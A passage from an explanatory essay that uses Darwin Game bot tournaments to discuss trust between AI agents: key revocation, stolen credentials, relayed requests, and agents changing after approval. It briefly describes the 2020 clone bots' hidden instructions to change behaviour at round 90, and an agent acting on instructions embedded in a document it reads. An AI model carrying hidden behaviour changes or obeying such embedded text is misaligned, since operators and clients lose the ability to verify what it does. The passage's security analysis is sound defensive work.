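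The owner of a system can also revoke a key, telling everyone to stop accepting it. The clique of 2001 shows that revocation can punish a traitor without saving the group. After the first round, loyal members held about 26 per cent of the pool and the mimics 13 per cent. Suppose the members could have started treating the mimics as outsiders at that point, and that all the other bots, including the mimics, responded to attacks as Mowshowitz's bot did. The scores per 100 turns would have been:

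| | Without revocation | With revocation |
|---|---|---|
| Loyal member | 189 | 176 |
| Mimic | 250 | 211 |
| Other outsider | 211 | 211 |

Revocation would have removed the mimics' whole advantage over other outsiders. But each loyal member would also have lost 13 points, because the mimics were among the few bots that cooperated fully with them. The clique would have shrunk faster. Threatening revocation before the game would have been more useful, because it might have persuaded the three authors to stay loyal.

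### Stolen keys and relayed requests

A thief who has a private key can sign anything its owner could, and the signatures will be valid. Operators can limit the damage by using keys or tokens that expire quickly. A one-year credential stolen at a random moment in its life remains useful for six months on average, and a one-hour credential for 30 minutes. Quick expiry doesn't help if the thief still has access to the machine and can collect each replacement.

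NIST also recommends tying a token to a private key and requiring whoever presents the token to prove possession of the key, so that a token copied from a log is useless by itself.

There is no recorded case of a stolen recognition signal deciding a Darwin Game. The Southampton team was the most exposed, because a rival with its leader's code could have exploited every ordinary member. The team could not have replaced a leaked code once the competition had begun, but an operator of deployed agents who discovers a theft can revoke the old key and issue a new one.

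On the internet, a trusted agent may pass on a stranger's request and sign it with its own key. The site can verify the agent but not who made the original request. Naming the site in the signed message does not help, because the agent did mean to contact that site. This kind of relaying has no real counterpart in the tournaments, since each pairing involved only two bots.

To judge such a request, the site would need to know what each party in the chain had permission to do. NIST mentions Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development that would carry this information from one agent to the next. Ghumare points out that passing the credentials themselves would be a mistake, because every agent along the chain could read them.

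### Changes after approval

The code of the 2020 clones already contained instructions to change their behaviour at round 90. An organiser who signed whole programs could have found these instructions by reading the code, and any later change to it would have invalidated the signature.

A deployed agent can change in ways that its signature does not cover. Its operator can replace the language model behind the address on its card, and the card stays valid because it describes the agent's skills and location, not the model. The agent may also act on instructions embedded in a document it reads.

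Even a change to the card may be undetectable to a client that sees only the new version. *Card Signing*, from the documentation for the agent-building toolkit AG2, explains that a server can alter its card for each request and that AG2 then signs the altered card automatically. The signature shows that the server published this version, but not that anyone reviewed it.

An inspector could approve one version of an agent for a limited time and sign a description of its model, instructions and tools. The operator would need a new approval for every update, even a one-line change to the instructions. Clients would also need a way to confirm that the approved version was answering them.
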